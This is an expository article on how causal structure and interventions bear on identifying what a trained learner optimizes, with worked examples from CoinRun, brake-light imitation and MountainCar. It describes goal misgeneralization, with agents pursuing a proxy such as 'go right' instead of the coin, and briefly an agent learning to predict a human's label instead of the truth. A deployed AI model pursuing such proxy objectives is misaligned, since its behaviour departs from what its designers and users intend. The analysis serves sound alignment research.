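# When Causal Structure and Interventions Identify What a Learner Is Optimizing

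## What does it mean to identify a learner's objective?

People often describe a trained machine learning system as having a goal, as when they say that a chess program tries to win or a delivery robot tries to reach the door. The *learned objective* of such a system is the goal that best describes its behavior, including in situations that its training did not cover. This goal may differ from the one its designers intended. Some other feature may accompany the intended target in every training case but not afterwards, and then we cannot tell from the training data which of the two the system follows. Work on this problem borrows from causal inference, which studies what happens when someone changes one part of a system, and from econometrics, which has had a formal theory of what can be determined from data since about 1950.

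The video game CoinRun shows how the problem arises. In the game, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used a version that gives 10 points for the coin and always places it next to the right-hand wall during training. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Two equally skilled players, one seeking the coin and the other just heading right, would both collect 10,000 points over 1,000 completed levels. If the coin were moved to a ledge halfway along, the first player would still earn 10 points per level, while the second would earn nothing unless it touched the coin by accident. When Langosco and colleagues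 moved the coin, their trained agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

### Three questions in one phrase

One way to build a player for this game is *behavioral cloning*. Engineers record an expert's screens and button presses, then use supervised learning to train a network to predict each press from the screen. The network plays by pressing the button it predicts the expert would press. Neither training nor play uses a reward.

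In *reinforcement learning*, the system plays the game itself, receives a numerical reward after each move, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) to increase the total reward. The engineers supply the reward function, which here gives 10 for the coin, and nobody has to demonstrate how to play.

*Reward learning* suits tasks whose reward function nobody can write down. An algorithm infers the reward function from human data, such as demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) or people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts at the task. Further training, usually reinforcement learning, then produces a policy that scores well on the inferred reward.

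To "identify the objective" in one of these settings may mean finding which features of the situation cause the expert's action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) ask this about behavioral cloning in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, which predicts braking very well but has no influence on it. Their answer is a list of the observation's components that influence the expert's action. Each component is either on the list or not, so *n* components allow 2ⁿ possible lists. With only the coin and the wall, there are four: the player responds to the coin, the wall, both or neither.

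A different question is what the reward function behind the labels is, meaning what the person who demonstrated or judged wanted. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) models a data source as a function *f* of the true reward *R\**. The algorithm observes *f*(*R\**), so any other reward *R′* with *f*(*R′*) = *f*(*R\**) fits the data equally well. In the coin game, a judge who likes coins and a judge who likes walls rank every pair of training-level recordings in the same order. Demonstrations can also leave the reward ambiguous. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a reward that is the same for every state and action. All behavior is optimal under that reward, so even flawless play is consistent with a player who has no preference among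 outcomes.

Finally, one may want the goal that predicts what the trained system will do in new situations, regardless of what people wanted it to do. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the *intended objective*, the reward that the engineers used, from the *behavioral objective*, the reward that the agent appears to optimize after the environment changes. They also allow that an agent may have no behavioral objective. Their definition attributes a goal only if the agent's movements are more probable, on average, under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. A character that gets stuck against an obstacle, for example, has failed without competently pursuing a different goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the same question as forecasting what an agent will do on unfamiliar levels, given its training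 history and its behavior on familiar ones.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, as the coin game shows. The engineers know the reward function exactly, since they wrote it, but the trained agent still runs past the coin. An expert who wants only coins may steer by the wall, because the coin is off the screen for most of the level and has always been there. The reward then depends on C, but W causes the action. If experiments instead show that the expert responds only to the coin, the expert may like coins or may just want to finish, since touching the coin also ends the level. And an agent that reliably heads right is easy to predict, even for someone who doesn't know what its trainers intended.

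The same gap appears outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns from always-correct labels to predict whether computer code is correct. The agent may learn to predict correctness, or it may learn to predict what label the human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, so perfect labels do not determine which one the agent learns.

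How much this matters depends on what the answer is for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that an engineer who only wants to copy a demonstrator can accept an incorrect account of the demonstrator's preferences as long as it helps the copying, but someone who wants to understand the demonstrator needs a correct one. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) show that an imitator can sometimes match an expert's reward even though the data do not determine how large that reward is.

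### Unlimited data

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) sets out the technical sense of "identify" for econometrics. Let φ be everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and let θ be what one wants to know. Then θ is *identifiable* if φ, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. In the coin game, φ contains the complete statistics of screens, moves and rewards on levels where the coin is at the wall, and θ might be whether the learner's objective is the coin or the wall. Both answers are compatible with the same φ, so θ is not identifiable from these levels.

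This problem differs from having too little data, although the two can look alike. Suppose that one level in fifty has its coin somewhere other than the wall. Unlimited data from that source would separate the two rewards, but a sample of 30 levels contains no such level about 55 percent of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). An engineer with such a sample can't tell the rewards apart, and neither can one whose generator always puts the coin at the wall. With 500 levels, the first engineer has only roughly one chance in 24,000 of still having seen no coin away from the wall, while the second could collect a million levels and still be unable to tell which reward is right. Lewbel places identification before estimation because no statistical method can converge on an answer that data from the full population would leave open.

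Whether an objective is identifiable depends on the stated assumptions as well as the data. Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment, because someone has to assume how the data arise and how the measurements work. An unidentifiable quantity may become identifiable when the assumptions or the kind of data change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for a particular model of slightly random behavior, demonstrations of the same reward in two sufficiently different environments recover the reward up to an added constant. Knowledge of the learning algorithm is also an assumption. If a researcher knew that a certain network learns positions more readily than objects, they could predict from coin-at-the-wall training alone that the agent will go right, but the reward behind the data would be as ambiguous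 as before.

We often don't need to identify a unique reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are optimal, so it doesn't matter for play whether a method can tell the doubled rewards from the originals. Skalse and colleagues define an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Confusing the coin with the wall is harmless in the game until a level separates them.

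*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if it separates the true goal from a proxy, an objective that agrees with the true goal in training but can diverge from it later. Such levels can be used in training, where their reward favors the true goal, or to test a finished system. Suppose an examiner considers "move right" and "get the coin" equally likely. An ordinary level doesn't change these odds, because both goals lead the agent to the wall. But suppose another level puts the coin on a ledge, where an agent heading right would pass it by 95 percent of the time and an agent seeking the coin only 5 percent. If the agent passes the coin on one such level, the odds become 19 to 1 in favor of "move right". A second such result, if independent of the first, raises them to 361 to 1. The examiner has still compared only two candidates. "Move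 to the wall" predicts much the same behavior, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favor "move right" over it.

### The causal vocabulary

Researchers use *structural causal models* to say exactly what moving the coin does and why watching it can't replace moving it. A structural causal model consists of variables, each computed from its direct causes and a noise term, and a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, leaving out the noise terms. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks according to the flame. When these conditions hold and the knob is at 3, the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

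An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it. Observing a variable can give information about its causes, but setting it by intervention does not. If someone forces the grill's flame down to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3. Someone who only sees a flame of 1 can infer that the knob is low. In the coin game, suppose a generator draws the level's length L from 50, 60, 70 and 80 with equal probability and puts both the wall and the coin at L. Seeing the coin at 50 makes it certain that the wall is at 50, so P(W = 50 | C = 50) = 1. Placing the coin at 50 by hand gives no information about the wall, so P(W = 50 | do(C = 50)) = 1/4.

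A *counterfactual* goes one step beyond an intervention. It describes what would have happened, had something been different, in a case whose outcome is already known. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which someone wins $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. Calling heads or tails makes no difference on average, but a person who called heads and lost would have won $10,000 by calling tails.

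The length L in the coin game is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables. A confounder can make two variables correlate when neither causes the other, and it can also distort or even reverse a real effect. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians choose a treatment by age. With one choice of the paper's numbers and 100 patients of evenly spread ages, treatment A would cure the youngest 40 and treatment B only the youngest 20, but the physicians give A to the oldest 20 and B to everyone else. The recorded recovery rates are then 0 percent for A and 25 percent for B. Under do(A) the rate would be 40 percent, and under do(B) 20 percent.

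*Selection* also creates correlations, through the rule that decides which cases enter the data. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits applicants with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. If half of all applicants have each ability, independently, then half of the academically strong students on campus are good at sport, while all of the students who are not academically strong are good at sport. Admission is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows running into it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that analysts can be misled by conditioning on a collider, just as they can by failing to condition on a confounder. Selection could also have produced the coin game's training set. A generator might scatter coins anywhere, and a filter might keep only the levels with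 the coin at the wall. The resulting levels could look exactly like those of a generator that always puts the coin at the wall.

The rule of *blocked paths* covers all these cases. A path is any route through the graph between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. According to Wang and colleagues, a path is blocked if it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider when neither the collider nor any of its direct or indirect effects is known. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are *d-separated* (the "d" stands for directional), and the model implies that they are independent given what is known. On the grill, once the gas level is known, the knob gives no further information about the flame.

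*Faithfulness* is the assumption that this works in reverse, so that every independence in the data reflects the graph. Suppose that coffee raises a student's test score by six points through alertness and lowers it by six through lost sleep. Coffee and scores would then be unrelated in the data, although coffee affects scores along both routes. Such exact cancellation takes a coincidence, and in linear models almost no choice of coefficients produces it. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that faithful distributions can lie arbitrarily close to unfaithful ones, which matters when the sample is finite.

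Another condition is *overlap*, which means that the data contain every relevant combination of feature values. Analysts usually adjust for a recorded confounder by comparing people who share its value and then averaging the differences. This fails in the clinic even if the records list every patient's age, because no age group received both treatments. The coin game has the same problem. The coin is at the wall in every training level, so even a complete record of both positions gives an analyst nothing to compare.

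## Why can observed data fail to separate a cause from its correlate?

A simplified coin game shows what the records lack. Each level has only two places, near (0) and far (1). A fair hidden bit U picks one of them, and the generator puts both the coin (C) and the wall (W) there, so C = W = U. Let Y be the place where the game gives its reward, which is the coin's place in the *coin model* (Y = C) and the wall's place in the *wall model* (Y = W).

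| U | C | W | Y in the coin model | Y in the wall model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Under both models, the record (C, W, Y) is (0, 0, 0) half the time and (1, 1, 1) the other half, so a particular sequence of *n* such records has probability (1/2)ⁿ. As *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) points out, two models with the same observed distribution give any finite sample the same likelihood.

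Now let someone move the wall to the far end and leave the coin where the generator put it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the standard recipe for this calculation, the *truncated factorization*. Write the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then delete the factor for the variable that the intervention sets. Here the factor for W goes, while those for U, C and Y stay:

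- Coin model: P(Y = 1 | do(W = 1)) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5
- Wall model: P(Y = 1 | do(W = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

This proves that the effect of moving the wall is not identifiable from the records. Any formula that used only the observed distribution would return the same number for both models, but the right answers differ. A few experiments would distinguish the models, though. If the reward turns up at the near end even once after someone has moved the wall to the far end, the wall model is false. Under the coin model, the chance that the reward never turns up at the near end in ten such trials is 1 in 1,024.

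The records narrow the answer. In half of the levels the wall is already far, so moving it far changes nothing, and the reward in those levels is far too. For the other half, the records don't show what would happen if the wall were far. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a method for such cases that Charles Manski published in 1990. It fills in the unseen outcomes first with all zeros and then with all ones. Here this gives an interval from 0.5, the coin model's value, to 1, the wall model's value. The interval's width is the share of levels in which the wall is not already far. If the generator chose the far end 90 percent of the time, the interval would run from 0.9 to 1.

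### Graphs with the same independences

The coin and wall models are indistinguishable because of the copying. If the wall sometimes stood apart from the coin, the coin model would imply that W gives no further information about Y once C is known, and the wall model would imply that C gives no further information about Y once W is known. An analyst could check which holds. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) likewise notes that two graphs may differ in the data they can produce, yet both may fit a particular dataset.

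For other pairs of graphs, the choice of numbers doesn't matter. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences, and then any distribution that one can produce, the other can produce too. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs without cycles are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among those whose two causes have no link between them. The chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y are equivalent, and in each of them X and Y are independent once Z is known. The collider X → Z ← Y is not equivalent to them, because there X and Y are independent until Z becomes known. Arrows can be reversed because, by Bayes' rule, P(X)P(Z | X) and P(Z)P(X | Z) are the same joint probability.

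*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through an example that can be pictured as three people passing on a yes or a no. In one version, X tells Z, who tells Y. In the other, Y tells Z, who tells X. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the starting message and each listener mishears 10 percent of the time. The records contain only the answer each person ended up with, and every frequency in them is the same in both versions. For example, all three people agree in 81 percent of cases, and X and Y agree in 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²). But suppose an outsider makes X hold "yes". Y then ends up with "yes" 82 percent of the time if the message starts with X, but 50 percent of the time if it starts with Y, because in that version changing X has no effect on Y.

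### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that these examples are typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* concerns three layers of facts about a system: observations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. For a given structural causal model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every other model that matches the first on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. If the intervention layer collapsed to the observation layer, observations would determine the effect of every intervention on the system.

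According to the theorem, the models in which any such collapse occurs have measure zero among all structural causal models over the same finite set of observed variables. This is the technical sense of "almost never". A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of having a collapse, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.5, though both are possible.

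Without assumptions, the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states this as a separate proposition. It has no exceptions, so it holds even for games that engineers build with exact rules. The step from interventions to counterfactuals does have exceptions. If X is a fair coin toss and Y simply copies X, experiments settle every counterfactual about them, as Bareinboim and colleagues show. Such exceptions have measure zero, but they can still matter in practice, because real systems are not drawn from a smooth distribution and exact rules are the kind of exception that measure zero allows.

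For any proposed causal model, one can build a rival that fits the same records but predicts different effects of interventions. If the observed variables depend on one another, the rival has a single hidden variable that drives all of them directly, with no arrows between them. In the coin game this gives C = W = Y = U, a third model that fits the same records, but in which moving the coin or the wall doesn't change the reward. If the observed variables are all independent, the rival contains an effect that the records don't show. Suppose that treatment and recovery look like two unrelated fair coin tosses. They may be unrelated, in which case treating everyone leaves recovery at 50 percent. Or hidden traits may decide both who gets treatment and who responds to it, so that the two influences cancel in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give such a model, in which treating everyone raises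 recovery to 75 percent.

A more powerful learner doesn't get around this. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that a suitable collection of neural networks can represent all three layers of any structural causal model with finitely many discrete observed variables, but that the hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks. Networks fitted perfectly to the coin game's records might have learned the coin model, the wall model or the rival with no arrows. Researchers dispute how far this limits large models trained on varied recordings. Observed data can also leave out much more than the choice between coin and wall. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a description of constant length covers everything observable, while the description of what interventions do grows with the square of the system's size.

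### Assumptions that escape the theorem

The theorem covers every conceivable model, so researchers avoid its conclusion by ruling some out. Most often, they assume that they know the causal graph. If they know that the message starts with X and that there are no hidden common causes, then P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), which is 82 percent in the records. If they know that it starts with Y, then P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y), which is 50 percent. In either case, they don't need to know how often people mishear.

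Faithfulness is a weaker assumption. When there are no hidden common causes, it lets an analyst identify the Markov equivalence class from the observed independences, but not which graph in the class is correct. In the message example, an analyst could rule out the collider but still wouldn't know who spoke first.

Restricting the form of the relationships can help identify more of the causal structure. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) reviews several such restrictions. A well-known one assumes linear effects, no hidden common causes and independent, non-Gaussian noise. For example, let X and a noise term N each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = X + N. Subtracting X from Z leaves N, which is independent of X. In the wrong direction, the best linear prediction of X from Z is Z/2, and the error is (X − N)/2. This error is always 0 when Z is 2 or −2,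 and always +1 or −1 when Z is 0. It is uncorrelated with Z but not independent of it, so the backward model fails. If X and N were both Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and the test could not identify which direction is causal.

Equal noise variances can also reveal the causal direction. In a chain where Z is 2X plus noise and Y is 2Z plus noise, with every noise variance equal to 1, the variances of X, Z and Y are 1, 5 and 21. The variable with the smallest variance comes first. But this ordering depends on the units. Someone who recorded X in units ten times smaller would get a variance of 100 and might put X last. *Guide, Not Bind* (2026) finds that fitting normalized correlations, a routine step in data analysis, removes this information.

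None of these restrictions would help with the coin game. Swapping the names "coin" and "wall" turns the coin model into the wall model and leaves every record unchanged. An assumption about noise, simplicity or functional form that treats all variables alike therefore allows both models or neither. Only an assumption specific to the coin, or data in which coin and wall differ, can distinguish the models.

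Ibeling and Icard show that no assumption strong enough to justify counterfactual conclusions in general can be statistically verified, even with unlimited ideal experiments. Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the system was built.

### When more data helps

An agent that runs past the coin may have trained on levels where the coin was always next to the wall. A hidden variable may have linked what the agent saw to the reward. Or the coin may occasionally have been away from the wall in training, and the agent learned to follow the wall anyway. People often call all of these "spurious correlation", but the three cases differ in whether more data of the same kind would help.

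The data lack overlap because the generator produces only two of the four combinations of the binary variables C and W. Four exact rules fit these two combinations: reward at the coin, reward at the wall, reward at the far position if either is far, and reward at the far position only if both are. A level with the wall far and the coin near would leave two rules. Those two differ only when the coin is beyond the wall, which the game may never allow. More levels from the same generator would not rule out any of the four. Recording U wouldn't help either, because U always equals both C and W. (Imitation learning can have the same problem when deterministic transitions make one recorded feature a fixed function of others.) Some theorems exclude this case by assumption. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026), for example, assumes that every combination of values has positive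 probability.

A hidden confounder can make W and Y correlate without either causing the other, even when every combination of their values appears in the data. Let H be a fair hidden bit, and let W and Y each match H 90 percent of the time, independently, with no effect of W on Y. Then W and Y are both 1 in 41 percent of cases, both 0 in another 41 percent, and different in the remaining 18 percent. The observed P(Y = 1 | W = 1) is 0.82, but P(Y = 1 | do(W = 1)) is only 0.5. A rival model without H, in which W directly causes Y to match it 82 percent of the time, produces the same observed frequencies but gives 0.82 for the intervention. A larger sample makes the estimate of 0.82 more precise but doesn't show which model is right. Manski's interval for the effect of setting W to 1 runs from 0.41 to 0.91, and more data doesn't narrow it.

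Hidden confounding can also cause a reversal like the one in the clinic. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who don't. Yet survival would be 25 percent if everyone took the drug and 40 percent if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the others. Physicians mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this population. An analyst who has blood-pressure records, and knows that nothing else affecting survival influences physicians' choices, can adjust for blood pressure and recover the 25 and 40 percent survival rates. Without those records, the comparison would still be misleading even with data on a million more patients.

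Measuring another variable, running a randomized trial or adding an assumption can help. In Bellot's example, an analyst with job-training records assumes that training comes before employment and never leaves anyone without a job they would otherwise have had. Under these assumptions, the records imply that if everyone were trained, the employment rate would be between 0.557 and 0.857. That range is narrower than the records alone would allow, but more records of the same kind would not reduce it to a single value.

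**Ignored exceptions.** Suppose instead that the reward depends only on the coin, with no hidden common cause, and that W agrees with C 95 percent of the time. All four combinations of C and W occur. Unlimited data would show that Y follows C in every one of them, so the reward rule is identifiable. A learner may still rely on W, because doing so costs little in training:

| | Relies on C | Relies on W |
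|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in training | 100% | 95% |
| Reward over 1,000 levels at 10 points each | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Correct predictions if W later becomes independent of C | 100% | 50% |
| Correct predictions if W later always differs from C | 100% | 0% |

The reward row assumes an agent that misses the coin whenever the wall is elsewhere. A network that outputs probabilities using only W does best by assigning 95 percent to the wall's location, for an average log loss of about 0.20. Pure guessing would give 0.69, and relying on C would give 0. The wall alone therefore provides about 71 percent of the possible improvement over guessing, and only one level in twenty favors the coin over the wall.

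More data of the same kind may help in this case, depending on why the learner ignores the exceptions. A small sample may contain only one or two exceptions, which a learner could easily mistake for noise. With 10,000 levels it would have about 500, all supporting the same conclusion. But relying on W would still give an error rate of 5 percent. Suppose that a training method adds a complexity penalty to the error rate, and that the penalty is 0.08 higher for detecting coins than for detecting walls. The method will select the wall whether it has a thousand levels or a billion, because the 0.05 error rate is smaller than the 0.08 extra penalty. If the extra penalty instead shrinks as the data grow, say as 80 divided by the number of levels, the method will switch to the coin after 1,600 levels.

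Changing the mix of levels works more directly. If engineers oversample the exceptions until they make up half of the training set, a learner that relies on W will be wrong half the time, and the penalty of 0.08 will no longer be enough to preserve that reliance. This requires the data to contain exceptions. Engineers can check whether they are rare or absent by counting how often each combination of C and W occurs. The count would not reveal a hidden confounder, because that variable is not in the table.

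## Why does behavioral cloning mistake effects for causes?

De Haan and colleagues' brake-light example compares two networks with the same architecture. Model A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, including the brake light, while Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or *causal confusion*. Its telltale sign is that a learner performs worse when given more information.

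Some numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a driver brakes in exactly those video frames in which a pedestrian is ahead, and the light shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. A recording of 1,000 frames contains five pedestrians, each in view for 20 frames:

| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Driver brakes | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | No | 895 |
| Yes | Off | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | On | Yes | 95 |
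| No | On | No | 5 |

A network that copies the light is wrong only in the 10 frames where the driver starts or stops braking, an error rate of 1 percent. Another network relies on a pedestrian detector that errs at random in 2 percent of frames, so it makes about 20 errors. An engineer who compares the two on held-out recordings will choose the one that copies the light, because the expert was driving in those recordings too.

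On the road, the network's own actions control the light. Because the car starts with the brake off, the light is off, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off. The car drives past all five pedestrians. The network with the worse validation score brakes in about 98 of the 100 frames with a pedestrian.

### The graph and Proposition 1

De Haan and colleagues draw a causal graph for a single time step *t*. The expert's action is Aᵗ, and the observation Xᵗ has several components. Zᵗ is the previous state and action. Arrows run from Zᵗ to every component of Xᵗ, and from some of these components to Aᵗ. The components with an arrow to Aᵗ are the causes of the action, and the others are nuisance variables.

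In the example, Zᵗ includes the previous braking, so it affects the light. It also affects whether a pedestrian is ahead now, which determines whether the driver brakes now. The light and the current braking therefore correlate through the path light ← Zᵗ → pedestrian → braking, which makes Zᵗ a confounder. When the network drives, it chooses the actions in Zᵗ. This changes how the light relates to what the expert would do, but the expert would still brake for pedestrians.

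Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner whose model is faithful and gives the same P(A | do(X)) as the expert's model for every state and action. Such a learner must have the expert's causal graph. The proof is short:

1. The intervention do(X) cuts every arrow from Z into X. After that, a component Xᵢ can be connected to A only by a direct arrow.
2. If the graph has no such arrow, Xᵢ and A are independent under the intervention. If it has one, faithfulness implies that they are dependent.
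3. The two models agree on all the interventional probabilities, so they agree on which components are independent of A. They therefore have the same arrows into A, which are the only arrows that were in question.

Faithfulness is necessary here because a learner could, for example, include the light in its formula with a weight of zero. It would then match the expert under every intervention, even though its graph would have an extra arrow.

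The proposition assumes that the learner already matches the expert under every intervention on the state, including combinations of features that may never occur on a road. It doesn't show that demonstrations alone can't produce such a learner. It also doesn't show that a car needs the right causal graph to drive well, since a car only has to act correctly in the states it reaches.

### Deterministic transitions

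Observation can also fail to reveal what causes the expert's action. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from recorded data, assumes faithfulness and tests for independences. In this graph, it would keep the arrow from Xᵢ to A only if Xᵢ gives some information about A when Z is already known. But if Xᵢ is a deterministic function of Z, it adds no information once Z is known, even if the expert relies on it entirely. This violates faithfulness, and the algorithm wrongly deletes the arrow.

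De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this with MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The previous position, velocity and action together determine the car's current position and velocity. The researchers added the previous action to the observation as a nuisance variable. They then estimated how many bits of information each input gives about the expert's next action:

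| Input | Cause of the expert's action? | Information about the action | Information once Z is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state variable | Yes | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second state variable | Yes | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Previous action | No | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

On its own, the previous action is more informative than one of the true causes. Once Z is known, all three figures are close to zero, which would suggest that the expert responds to none of these inputs. Because the previous action is part of Z, its true figure in the last column is exactly 0, so the 0.027 must be estimation error. The figures for the two true causes are smaller than that error.

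De Haan and colleagues conclude that finding the causes requires interventions, and they propose two algorithms that use them. But their table rules out only tests that condition on Z. An analyst could hold the current position and velocity fixed and check whether the previous action still helps to predict the next one. This would work if the recordings showed the same position and velocity after different previous actions. A deterministic expert in a deterministic environment may rarely or never satisfy this overlap condition.

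### Adding the previous action

To measure the harm, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies with identical architectures on the same demonstrations. They used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One policy in each pair received the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, this was an extra number in the observation, which they replaced with random noise for the other policy. In the Atari games, it was a small symbol drawn on the screen.

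All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol had the lower validation loss but earned less reward when it played.

The researchers had planted the nuisance variable in these tests, so they also pointed to a driving study that was not designed to look for causal confusion. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks received a front view of the road and a generated view from above, which could include the car's recent path. The team measured perplexity on held-out expert driving,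 where a lower score means a better fit, and then let the networks drive in eight new locations.

| View from above | Perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel, no history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Facing the direction of travel, with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| North at the top, no history | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
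| North at the top, with history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

Adding history improved the fit in both views but made the driving much worse, although collision rates varied widely between runs. The original paper attributes this to overfitting to the expert's data and doesn't mention causes. The table shows the symptom that causal confusion would produce, but it doesn't show that the networks were copying past behavior, because nobody changed the history input while holding the rest of the scene fixed.

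### Confounding or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that this failure occurs but attribute it instead to *covariate shift*, in which a learner encounters some inputs more often than they appeared in its training data, while the right response to each input stays the same. In driving, the learner's own actions cause the shift. If it brakes by mistake, its next input shows that braking, and it keeps braking.

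Spencer and colleagues object to the causal account because nothing in de Haan and colleagues' graph is hidden. The observation includes everything the expert responds to, so P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X). In the brake-light table, the driver brakes in all five frames that show a pedestrian and no light, and would do the same if someone disconnected the light. Behavioral cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every relevant state and a network that could represent that policy. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to too little data or to a network that cannot represent the expert. In either case some error remains, and it falls on the inputs where feedback does the most damage.

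Stéphane Ross and colleagues proved that the learner's expected number of wrong steps is at most T²ε, where ε is its error rate on the expert's states and T is the number of steps in a run. The learner has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it acts wrongly for up to T further steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps.

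Spencer and colleagues recommend different remedies for different tasks:

- If the network can represent the expert's policy, engineers should collect more data and use a sufficiently flexible network.
- If it cannot, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visited, someone has to ask the expert what to do there, as the DAgger method does.
- If it cannot, but the expert visited all of those states at least occasionally, engineers can run the learner in a simulator and reweight the existing demonstrations to match the states it reaches.

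Reweighting would work in the brake-light example. The network that copies the light meets a pedestrian with the light off in 100 of every 1,000 frames, but the recording has only five such frames, so each gets a weight of 20. This raises the weighted error of copying the light from 1 percent to 10 percent. The detector's error stays at about 2 percent, so the engineer now picks the detector.

Spencer and colleagues also reran standard benchmarks with 25 expert demonstrations each, giving some of the cloned policies the previous action. In MountainCar, the average score was −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. De Haan and colleagues had found that the previous action hurt performance there, and Spencer and colleagues attribute the different result to stronger optimization and different networks. The result was less clear for Walker2d,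 a simulated two-legged robot, where the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451 but scores varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues consider these benchmarks too easy to reproduce the compounding errors that engineers see in real robots.

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies when the learner's inputs leave out something that the expert responded to. Suppose the driver sees every pedestrian, but the network receives only the light and the imperfect detector's output. Out of every 1,000 frames, the detector reports a pedestrian while the light is off in an average of 4.9 frames with a real pedestrian and 17.9 without one. The best prediction for these frames is therefore that the driver won't brake. The most accurate rule is to brake only if the detector reports a pedestrian *and* the light is on, which has an error rate of 0.7 percent, compared with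 2 percent for the detector alone. On the road, a network that follows this rule never brakes, because the light never comes on.

More data and a larger network would only strengthen this rule. Reweighting by the learner's inputs wouldn't help, since all frames with the same detector output and light get the same weight, and the odds stay at 4.9 to 17.9. Removing the light from the inputs would help. About 98 of the 116 frames in which the detector reports a pedestrian contain one, so a network without the light learns to brake. The pedestrian is a hidden confounder here, and Spencer and colleagues agree that in such cases cloning can fail even with unlimited data.

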